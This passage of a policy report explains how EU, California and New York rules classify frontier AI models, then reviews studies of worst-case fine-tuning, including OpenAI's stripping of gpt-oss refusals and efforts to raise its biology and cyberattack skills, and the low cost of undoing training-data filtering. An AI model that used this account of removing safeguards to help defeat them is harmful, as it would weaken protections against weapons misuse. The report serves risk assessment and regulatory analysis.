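- a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- a public summary of the content it used for training

Providers that release a model's weights under a free and open-source license don't owe the first two duties, unless the model has systemic risk. None of the four requires a provider to test for weapons-related abilities or to filter dangerous requests.

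The heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk. Their providers must evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the physical equipment it runs on against cyberattack. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

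A model usually enters this class through its training compute. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", and its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. In doing so, the Commission considers factors such as the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy and number of users. The Act presumes a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

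When a provider notifies the Commission that its model has crossed the compute threshold, it can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can accept or reject the argument, in principle on the basis of the model's capabilities. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons. The Commission can also change the compute threshold as technology develops.

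### Relief under the Code of Practice

The Act leaves the details of these duties to a code that companies may sign. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to the few providers of models with systemic risk. The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta. The AI company xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

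Signatories have to carry out a full risk assessment before they put a model with systemic risk on the market. Between full assessments they can use lighter-touch evaluations, such as automated tests, which don't have to meet the Code's standards for full evaluations. Each company chooses the trigger points for these lighter evaluations, which can depend on time, training compute, stage of development or the number of people with access. OpenAI's framework gives two examples, the release of an updated model and a reason to think a model's risk has materially changed.

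The most important relief is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one the signatory already understands, which Appendix 2.2 of the safety chapter calls a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have gone through the full assessment, with acceptable risks and a report to the EU's AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The signatory must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

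The new model then has to meet three conditions for each systemic risk on which the company wants relief:

1. The company doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any of the relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error.
3. The company knows of no difference in the model's design, abilities, tendencies, permissions or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk, and has no other reason to think the risk is greater.

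If a model qualifies for a particular risk, the company doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators for that risk. A model that qualifies for every systemic risk also needs no regular updates to its safety report and no published summary of it. Normally, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model is similarly safe or safer, its capabilities haven't materially changed, or a more capable model is due in less than a month. A template for company frameworks by METR (2025), which draws mainly on the Code, has a separate section on similarly safe or safer models.

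These conditions are stricter than they look, as Haiku 4.5 shows. It scored higher than Sonnet 4 on the first long virology task. If the benchmarks included that task, Haiku 4.5 would have failed the second condition in a comparison with Sonnet 4 under the Code. Anthropic based its own decision on the results as a whole, so several low scores could outweigh one high one. Comparing Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.1 would have avoided this problem, because Opus 4.1 scored higher still on that task. But Opus 4.1 also had stronger safeguards, so Haiku 4.5 could have failed the third condition.

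The relief also depends on the reference model keeping its status as safe. If it loses that status, the company has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped for the newer model. The weakest part of the scheme is the exception for models on the market before July 2025, because some may never have been assessed as thoroughly as the Code now requires.

Signatories are also exempt from the Code's security commitment for any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little by stealing it. As open-weight models improve, the exemption will cover more models, including some that would have needed strong security when they were new. It is also hard to say which of two models is less capable when each is better at something. A model that is weaker in general could still be stronger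 in virology.

Small firms mostly get relief from paperwork. Small and medium-sized enterprises, generally those with fewer than 250 employees, can give less detail in their safety reports to reflect their limited capacity, and so can somewhat larger "small mid-caps". They can also ask the AI Office for help with some commitments. But a small company whose model has systemic risk must still assess and reduce that risk. In its advice to the industry, Anthropic similarly suggests that whoever decides which developers must provide risk analyses should try to spare smaller ones unnecessary burdens.

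### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. It classes such a developer as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Every developer above the compute limit must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model, covering, for example, intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It can't make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish employees who report serious dangers.

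Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments in the release reports, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Each violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million.

These duties apply whatever the model's test results. A large developer whose model took more than 10^26 operations to train owes the reports even if the model is below every threshold in the developer's framework. The model's abilities affect which safeguards that framework requires.

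So it matters which document counts as the framework. In California, OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework and keeps its more ambitious Preparedness Framework separate. Promises that appear only in the Preparedness Framework are probably harder for the state to enforce. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. Google doesn't appear to have one, according to the GovAI commentary. The commentary tentatively welcomes this because its author saw no need for a separate document.

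New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 differed from California's SB 53, but amendments have since brought the two laws close together, with the same limits of 10^26 operations and $500 million. New York's is stricter on incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours, and on repeat violations, which can bring penalties of up to $3 million. The act also creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

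Neither law imposes any duties on a developer for a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, whatever the model can do. A company with little revenue doesn't have to publish a framework, even if it spends billions of dollars of investors' money on training. SB 53 also excludes harm from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. Its main duties concern catastrophic risk, so they don't cover the smaller attacks that models below the threshold are more likely to assist.

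In the United States, these duties still come from the states. As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no comparable law, although bills on frontier AI are pending.

### Why laws count computing power

Legislators use training compute because a developer can estimate it before the model exists. For a typical language model, a common approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

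Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 2.4 × 10^25 operations. Its developer would know from the training plan that the model would exceed the EU's limit, and could prepare for the extra duties. However, developers can't test for dangerous abilities until there is a model to test, and experts may disagree about what the result means.

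Compute is also harder to manipulate than a test score. A developer can get a low score by making little effort to draw out what a model can do, but training leaves records of chip and electricity use. Because large training runs are expensive, a compute limit automatically exempts most small firms and university researchers.

The compute threshold nevertheless misses some dangerous models. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over three years, and California's law would no longer cover new models with that ability, even though they would be just as dangerous. Distillation can have the same effect much faster, because a small model can learn from a large one's answers at a fraction of the original cost. The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act tried to address this by also covering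 models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

Improvements that come after training, such as better tools or more computing for each answer, don't show up in the count of training operations. Specialized biology models can also be important with far less training than a chatbot. For that reason, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for most models but only 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences.

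Compute limits also cover some models that aren't capable enough to need stricter duties. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations using 2023 methods is over the EU's limit, although newer models below the limit may be more capable. A developer might also train on poor data and end up with a weak model that is over the limit. In either case, the provider has to spend time on an assessment or persuade the Commission that its model is an exception.

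In the EU, the Commission can correct some errors by designating small models and exempting large ones. California has no such procedure. SB 53 instead requires the state's technology department to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can change them. This makes the law more predictable for developers but slower to change when a small model turns out to be dangerous.

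### Triggers based on benchmarks

Experts advising the Commission's Joint Research Centre have suggested using benchmark results instead. This would fit the Act, which defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act also lets the Commission add benchmarks and other indicators to its classification rules. But which models a benchmark trigger covered would depend on how it was designed.

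A capability threshold can be a fixed score or a distance from the best model. Suppose the best model scores 160 on a general index and the law covers every model within 10 points of it. A model that scores 152 would be covered. If the best score rose to 175, the same model would no longer be covered, although it could do as much harm as before. A fixed limit of 150 would still cover it, along with more and more other models as the field improves. A fixed score better matches the absolute weapons thresholds in company policies, while a relative one is closer to the Act's definition.

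A general score can also hide differences in dangerous abilities. On Anthropic's capability index, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 167.93 and the larger Claude Opus 5.5 scored 169.12, so almost any trigger based on that index would treat them alike. Yet Anthropic estimates that Sonnet 5.5 is well below Opus 5.5 in the abilities needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and gives it narrower safeguards. A trigger based on biology tests would distinguish the two models better, but it would need frequent revision because models soon reach top scores on such tests. Someone would also have to check that developers had made a real effort to get good results from their models.

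A low compute limit could determine which models take quick benchmark tests, and the results could determine which models get a full assessment. Suppose 100 models a year exceed the limit, the quick tests cost $20,000 per model, and a full assessment costs $2 million. Fully assessing every model would cost $200 million. If the quick tests selected 15 for full assessment, the total would be $32 million. The low limit would still exempt the smallest developers, and the tests would find some capable models that a higher limit would miss. The savings would be worthwhile only if the quick tests rarely missed a dangerous model, so the tests should be sensitive, even if that means many false alarms.

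### Three invented models

The table applies these rules to three models, all offered in the EU and the United States. Their developers keep the weights on their own servers and have signed the EU's Code.

- **The small model** has 3 billion parameters and saw 10 trillion tokens in training. Its developer is a start-up with $20 million in annual revenue.
- **The mid-sized model** has 200 billion parameters and saw 20 trillion tokens. Its developer has $300 million in revenue, and the model is similarly safe or safer than an earlier one for every systemic risk.
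- **The model just under a threshold** has a trillion parameters and saw 25 trillion tokens. Its developer has $5 billion in revenue, and its biology results are slightly below the developer's lower threshold.

| | Small | Mid-sized | Just under a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.8 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| Developer's own policy | Only what the start-up has chosen to promise | Typically automated tests and ordinary safeguards | Further testing, and the heavier safeguards if the developer can't rule the capability out |
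| EU duties for all general-purpose models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU duties for systemic risk | No, unless the Commission designates the model | Yes, but without outside evaluators, a published summary or regular report updates | Yes, in full |
| California's SB 53 | None | None | Safety framework, release report with risk assessments, incident reports and summaries of internal risks |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | None | None | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours |

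If the third developer had only $300 million in revenue, California would no longer require a safety framework or risk assessments from it, although its model would be just as close to the threshold. If the start-up had distilled its small model from a much stronger one, the small model might be able to help a novice make a known weapon, and the start-up would still have no duties under the American laws. The Commission could designate the model, but it would first have to find out what the model can do, and no law in the table requires the start-up to run the test that would show this.

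## How far fine-tuning can raise a model's dangerous capability

Fine-tuning a model after its developer has tested it can remove the model's refusals, bring out an ability it already has, or teach it something new. One training run may do all three, but these changes differ in cost and in whether they can move a model across a capability threshold.

Removing a model's refusals is the easiest change to make by fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers could consistently undo earlier safeguards within several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer, where a step is one update of the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users have neither the skill nor the motive to do this. But one person can do it and share the result, and people have already published such versions of many open models. Removing refusals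 adds no ability, so it can't take a model past a threshold if the developer tested a version that doesn't refuse.

Bringing out an existing ability takes more work. A model may have enough knowledge of biology to find a mistake in a laboratory protocol, but miss it because it searches the web badly or stops too soon. Fine-tuning on similar tasks can fix these weaknesses without adding much knowledge. If the model then scores above the threshold, the developer's earlier elicitation was too weak, and the model was probably above the threshold before the fine-tuning.

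Teaching a model something new requires data it hasn't learned from, people who can choose that data, and more computing power the more the model has to learn. Such teaching is the only one of the three effects that could take a correctly tested model over a threshold. The main question for a developer releasing weights is therefore how much an outsider could teach the model, and what resources that would take.

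### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

Before releasing two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous fine-tuning could make them. It fine-tuned a nearly finished version of the larger model, which has 117 billion parameters, to be as dangerous as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment.

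OpenAI asked whether a skilled attacker could bring the model up to the High threshold for biology or cyberattack. It also asked whether the release would add much to what people could already do with other open-weight models, because it gives this marginal risk more weight when it can't take a release back. It left out automated AI research because the model was far from that threshold and a little extra training was unlikely to get it there.

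The imagined attacker has technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialized data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. That budget is large compared with the cost of the original training run, which took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). At $4 an hour, the run would cost about $8.4 million, so even $1 million would buy roughly an eighth of the computing it used.

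OpenAI first removed gpt-oss's refusals by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general tests. For biology, OpenAI then trained the model to use a web browser and gave it biology and chemistry questions from public and internal collections. In early results, the model was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so OpenAI used its closed model o3 to plant errors in existing protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them.

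For cyberattack, OpenAI trained the model on 264 hacking exercises that require finding a hidden piece of text. The model had a terminal with standard security tools and a browser that blocked websites containing solutions. OpenAI kept the professional-level exercises out of training and used them for the final test, along with five simulated networks that require a longer chain of actions.

OpenAI mainly compared the fine-tuned model with o3, which it had already judged to be below High. For biology, it used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. It also tested three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The fine-tuned model did well on biology tests of written knowledge but less well on those of practical troubleshooting.

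| Biology test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions about biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten know-how and troubleshooting | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% on average | Above the average |
| Finding mistakes in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | 42% for the median expert | Below the median |
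| Finding mistakes in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% for a strong individual | Below that level |

The released model scored zero on the long written questions because it refused to answer them. A developer relying on that score would have concluded that the model knew almost nothing about the subject.

On all but one of these tests, o3 clearly beat the fine-tuned model. The exception is the multiple-choice test of know-how, where Wallace and colleagues put the fine-tuned model one point above o3, but OpenAI's model card lists o3 as the best performer. SecureBio also ran four biology tests of its own, on which the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

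Cyber training made little difference. Scores on the professional exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and ended 3 percentage points below o3's. No model completed any of the five simulated networks unaided. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not raise its scores. The browser didn't help much: the model made no attempt to use it 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Most failures came from poor time management, clumsy use of tools and abandoning good approaches too early, and more hacking practice didn't fix these problems.

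Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and giving the model a browser. The experiment thus revealed plenty of hidden ability but little sign that OpenAI could teach the model much more, partly because the model had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning. A model with less prior training might have gained more.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area. OpenAI also concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological ability available in open models but would not significantly advance it. On most biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to gpt-oss. OpenAI didn't fine-tune those other models, so it probably underestimated how dangerous they could become and overestimated what gpt-oss added.

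The biology verdict of "below High" was a close one. METR describes o3 as near the High threshold because it beat the expert baselines on three of four biology tests and missed only on ProtocolQA. The argument that a model slightly weaker than o3 was safe to release therefore depended heavily on its weakness at troubleshooting laboratory work.

### METR's review of the experiment

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to examine the method while it could still be changed. They saw an early draft, details of the training data and results from a similar experiment on another OpenAI model, o4-mini. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11.

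METR made 17 of the recommendations and marked six as urgent. In its published review, it counts five of the six as carried out:

- OpenAI corrected ProtocolQA, which had overstated performance, and tested all the models again.
- It added the protocols with planted errors to the biology training.
- It published a plot of how biology scores change when the model makes more attempts.
- It spelled out the attacker's assumed money, skills and data.
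- It reported results for a version with only the refusals removed, so readers could separate unwillingness from inability.

These changes made the experiment a harder test of the model. The extra training data targeted its weakest skill, and the corrected ProtocolQA better measured whether the training had worked. OpenAI also built TroubleshootingBench from protocols that experts had used themselves and that were not online, so the model could not have memorized them.

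METR's remaining urgent request was for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, and OpenAI only partly addressed it. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders can therefore see that the fine-tuned model was generally weaker than o3, but not how far either model was from High. OpenAI should have published that distance, because it is the most important number for a release that OpenAI can't undo.

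OpenAI also declined three urgent recommendations from the wider group of reviewers. The first was to let the model choose the best of several attempts in every test. OpenAI had tried this in some of the cyber tests and expected little from repeating it elsewhere. The second was to drop ProtocolQA because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly, but OpenAI thought dropping it would leave a large gap. The third was to add a comparison with closed models that refuse questions. OpenAI expected this to reveal little because closed models rarely refused the harmless test questions.

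METR did not endorse the experiment as a whole or assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI had asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published review. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the final paper, but METR says its conclusions did not change.

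### Leaving dangerous material out of training

If fine-tuning mostly brings out what a model already knows, a developer could try to keep the model from learning dangerous material. The usual method is to filter it out of the data for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text.

OpenAI removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology collections. To see whether the halving mattered, it compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which was trained on the full amount and had similar general ability. After the same training to remove refusals, the two models did about equally well on biology, so this modest cut seems to have had little effect.

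O'Brien and colleagues filtered training data much more strictly. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. The strictest filter dropped about 8% of pretraining documents, those containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. They then tested the models on knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. On questions that the models could not guess by comparing the answer choices, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance, and their general abilities did not suffer.

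The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on relevant scientific papers. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid the other models' safeguards.

This is a large relative improvement, but the attack is still cheap. The 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of the 550 billion used to train the model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such attack takes about 10 hours on a single advanced chip and costs roughly $50. This estimate assumes that the attacker has a suitable dataset and knows how to fine-tune a model, which may be the harder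 part.

Filtering also fails when someone supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models questions and a passage containing the answer, and the filtered models did well. Another safeguard, which disrupts how a model processes dangerous topics, blocked this approach, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together. If the information is easy to find, however, a person could look it up without the model, so the uplift may be small.

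**More precise filters.** A filter that drops whole documents loses useful text and can miss a dangerous sentence in a harmless article. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested removing individual tokens instead. It used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the rest of biology. The largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Token filtering was ten times as resistant to fine-tuning as a leading method for removing knowledge after training.

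Both kinds of filtering worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging for larger models. But a filter needs reliable labels for what to remove, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies getting those labels at scale as a critical difficulty. Rathi and Radford found that a poor classifier can still work if it removes more text and the developer spends more on pretraining.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) combined data filtering with active suppression. Glarou and Jaggi removed medical documents from the training data, but every 50 training steps they used some of those documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical fine-tuning each model needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. A billion-parameter model needed 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million with the added suppression,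 about 20 times as many. In their smallest model, suppression increased the number of tokens needed only threefold.

But fine-tuning on 2.09 million tokens still takes less than a minute on one H100 chip, or about 1.3 × 10^16 operations at roughly six operations per parameter per token. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack, the suppressed model also lost its advantage over token filtering on medical exam questions. Suppression made the attack take twenty times as much compute, which is still too little to protect anything, though it may become a real obstacle in much larger models.

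### Filtering in specialized biological models

Specialized biological models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They are usually small and open-weight, and some developers leave virus data out of their training as a safeguard. The data is mostly public, so an attacker can often find what the developer removed.

Evo 2 learns from DNA and other genetic sequences. As a safeguard, its developers excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested this safeguard on a 7-billion-parameter version of the model. After 50 fine-tuning steps on related viruses, which took 0.72 hours of H100 time, the model predicted sequences from an unseen virus species about as well as harmless sequences from its original training. Fine-tuning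 helped less when the test viruses were more distantly related to those used for fine-tuning. In one such case, 2,000 steps brought no significant improvement.

They also measured how well the model ranked the effects of mutations in human viruses, on a scale from 0 (no relation to laboratory results) to 1 (a perfect ranking). Fine-tuning for 28.9 hours raised the average score from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of a model trained without the filter. On a very similar set of tests, Wei and colleagues reached 0.159 without changing the model, by fitting a simple formula to its internal activity. Some of the ability that fine-tuning seemed to teach was therefore already in the model. They stress that even the improved scores are modest and don't show a real-world threat.

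Wei and colleagues had no unfiltered version of Evo 2 for comparison. Maiwald and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere, made this kind of comparison by training protein models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters from scratch, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins, especially the larger models, and barely affected most other tasks.

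Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost performance. This took at most 0.44 × 10^18 operations for the model with 150 million parameters and between 14 and 24 × 10^18 for the largest, at a cost of $47 to $79. Even fine-tuning on laboratory data from non-viral proteins closed between a third and two-thirds of the largest model's original gap in predicting the effects of viral mutations, depending on the test set.

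The table compares the attacks. The costs aren't directly comparable because each group used a different standard for success.

| Study | Model and missing material | Result of fine-tuning | Approximate computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Language model, 6.9 billion parameters; biological threats | Resisted for up to 305 million tokens | $50 |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Language model, 1 billion parameters; medicine | Matched an unfiltered model after 2.09 million tokens, despite suppression | A few cents |
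| Wei and colleagues | Evo 2, 7 billion parameters; viruses of humans, other animals and plants | Came close to an unfiltered model of another type | $116, at $4 an hour |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Protein model, 3 billion parameters; viral proteins | Matched an unfiltered model | $47 to $79 |

These prices are far below the budget of the attacker OpenAI imagined. Filtering can still stop people who lack suitable data or don't know how to fine-tune a model, and it makes casual misuse harder. But a developer shouldn't assume that a filtered model can never learn the missing material. Controlling the data may be better protection. Maiwald and colleagues found that models generally stayed weak on a viral family until they had trained on its sequences.

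None of these experiments covers cyberattack. Filtering would probably be harder there, because an attacker's knowledge overlaps so much with ordinary programming and defense.

### Gains from cheap improvements after training

An older estimate suggests how much improvements after training can raise a model's capability in general. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed five kinds of published techniques: tools, better prompts, software that organizes a model's work, ways of choosing among several answers, and ways of generating training data. They expressed each gain as the increase in training compute that would have produced it.

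Most of the techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Where a technique required fine-tuning, this typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations could therefore perform on some task like one trained with 1.5 × 10^25. It would still fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25, because that threshold is based on training operations rather than performance.

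Davidson and colleagues' estimate is now mostly of historical interest. They ran no experiments of their own. A technique that helps greatly with one task may also do nothing for another, so one can't simply multiply the gains from different techniques. Developers have since built many of these techniques into their models. OpenAI, for example, had already trained gpt-oss to reason at length, browse the web and run code, which leaves outsiders fewer easy improvements to find.

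Even so, the same weights can produce very different scores depending on how someone runs them. Users of gpt-oss can choose how long the model reasons before it answers and whether it can use tools. The table shows how these choices affect the scores of gpt-oss-120b, with no extra training.

| Test | Short reasoning, no tools | Long reasoning, no tools | Long reasoning with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
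| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 50.4% | 92.5% | 97.9% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 67.1% | 80.1% | 80.9% |
| Very hard questions in many fields (Humanity's Last Exam) | 5.2% | 14.9% | 19.0% |

A developer that tested only short answers would badly underestimate this model. OpenAI used the longest reasoning setting in its worst-case experiment, so its results already included the gains from longer reasoning. Running the model even longer added little. On biology tests, taking the most common answer from many attempts didn't improve scores. On cyberattack tests, letting the model choose the best of several next moves helped only slightly, and no additional method OpenAI tried added more than four percentage points.

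Repeated attempts can matter more when the attacker can tell which one worked. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per exercise to solve 75% of the professional hacking exercises. Someone looking for flaws in a private copy of open-source software might be able to make that many attempts, but on a live system, hundreds of failures would probably alert the defenders. A model with the same score can therefore be more dangerous when the attacker has a private copy of the target.

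Anterola and colleagues fix a token budget for their proposed cyber threshold, but a determined attacker may spend more.

### What a worst-case test can miss

OpenAI's experiment is the most thorough public attempt to find the upper limit of an open-weight model's dangerous capability before its release, but it measured what one company could do with the methods of mid-2025. OpenAI ran the model with fairly simple software, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more elaborate systems, in which a model hands parts of a task to other copies of itself, had done better in other research. Anyone who has the gpt-oss weights can also apply methods invented since OpenAI's tests.

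OpenAI's specialized training sets were small and left out important skills. For example, the hacking exercises included no real flaws that were still unknown to the software's makers, and a government or security company might have a large private collection of these. OpenAI also didn't try further pretraining on the biology documents it had filtered out, which might have added knowledge that reinforcement learning could not. The comparison with o4-mini suggests that the gain would be limited, but it tested only the effect of halving some biology data.

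**Better-funded modifiers.** METR points out that OpenAI's imagined attack scenario leaves out a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then releases the new weights. Such a company might mean no harm, but an attacker could start from its model, which would already have much of the specialized knowledge, and pay only to remove its refusals. The budget OpenAI assumes for one attacker therefore doesn't limit the total that a series of modifiers could spend on the same weights.

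The gpt-oss result can't be assumed to hold for a more capable base model. Wallace and colleagues warned in 2025 that even small open-weight models might reach the High threshold if progress continued at a similar pace. If a new model appears to be just below the threshold, removing its refusals and giving it a browser could be enough to show that it is above. The filtering experiments don't settle the question either, because their largest models had only about 7 billion parameters. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models learned faster from each fine-tuning step but had more to recover, so they needed more fine-tuning overall. Nobody knows whether that pattern holds for models hundreds of times larger.

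## Rules for models whose capability could be raised later

Suppose a developer sets a capability threshold at 60 points on a test and leaves a safety buffer of 5 points. Its new model scores 50, so the developer releases it with light safeguards. Four months later another company spends about $30,000 fine-tuning the model on laboratory work, and the new version would score 63. The developer's result was correct on the day of the test, but it doesn't describe the model people now use.

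Perhaps nobody here has broken a rule. The developer may not know about the fine-tuning, the other company may never have run the test, and a regulator that counts training operations would see almost no change. A rule for such cases has to specify who must act and when. The developer could act before release, the modifier could act before or after changing the model, and whoever controls the weights could prevent the change.

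### Classifying a model by what it could become

The most direct solution is to apply the threshold to the most capable version that someone could plausibly make. OpenAI did this by fine-tuning a version of gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible before releasing the model. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy similarly required the company to show that any model needing full testing was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". "Widely accessible" meant available to a moderately resourced group.

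In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) argue that regulators should require original developers to work out which modifications to their models could raise the risk to an unacceptable level, and to add safeguards where feasible. This puts the duty on the party that usually has the most money and expertise, while it can still change its plans.

The weakness of these rules is that they depend on what "could" be done to a model. Someone with an unlimited budget could make almost any model dangerous, since enough extra training amounts to building a new model. The developer therefore has to assume a budget, a level of skill and a period of time, and the model's classification can depend on these assumptions. In the example above, a developer that assumed a budget of $10,000 might have classified the model as safe, while one that assumed $30,000 would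 not.

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, know of no technique for calculating an upper limit on how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behavior, and they doubt that one will appear soon. A developer can only fine-tune the model and test the result, as OpenAI did, and an outsider with better data might raise its capability further.

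### Leaving a wider safety buffer

A developer can instead widen the safety margin to allow for later improvements. The EU's Code of Practice calls on signatories to include a safety margin that accounts for capability improvements after the assessment, but it doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

The right width for the buffer depends on how long it has to last. The 15-point buffer in the earlier example included 5 points for techniques that might appear before the next assessment. A developer that releases a model's weights won't be able to add safeguards to downloaded copies at that assessment, so its allowance for new techniques has to cover the whole period in which people use the model. If new techniques add 5 points every six months and people use the model for three years, the allowance grows from 5 points to 30 and the buffer from 15 to 40. With a threshold of 60, only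 models that score below 20 would then qualify for light duties.

Thirty points is probably too many, because the easy improvements run out. But a buffer designed for six-month testing is clearly too narrow for open weights. A wide buffer doesn't need cooperation from the people who modify the model, although it puts the heavier duties on a larger number of harmless models.

### Retesting after a change

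A developer that keeps control of a model can use a narrower buffer and retest the model when something changes. The table compares three rules for deciding when to retest.

| Rule | What triggers a new assessment | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 2.2 (since replaced) | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation | A sharp gain in one narrow skill between assessments |
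| Google's framework, version 3.1 | A new version is materially more capable, and this could undermine the reason for accepting the risk | A narrow gain that general benchmarks don't show |
| EU Code of Practice | The company has reasonable grounds to think that its reason for accepting the risk no longer holds | Changes that the company never hears about |

Anthropic's fourfold trigger measured performance, so a change counted as a fourfold rise if it improved a model as much as four times the training compute would have, even if the change itself took very little compute. The company compared each model with the last one to go through full testing, so small improvements accumulated. Three successive improvements worth 1.6 times each would come to about 4.1 times and set off the trigger.

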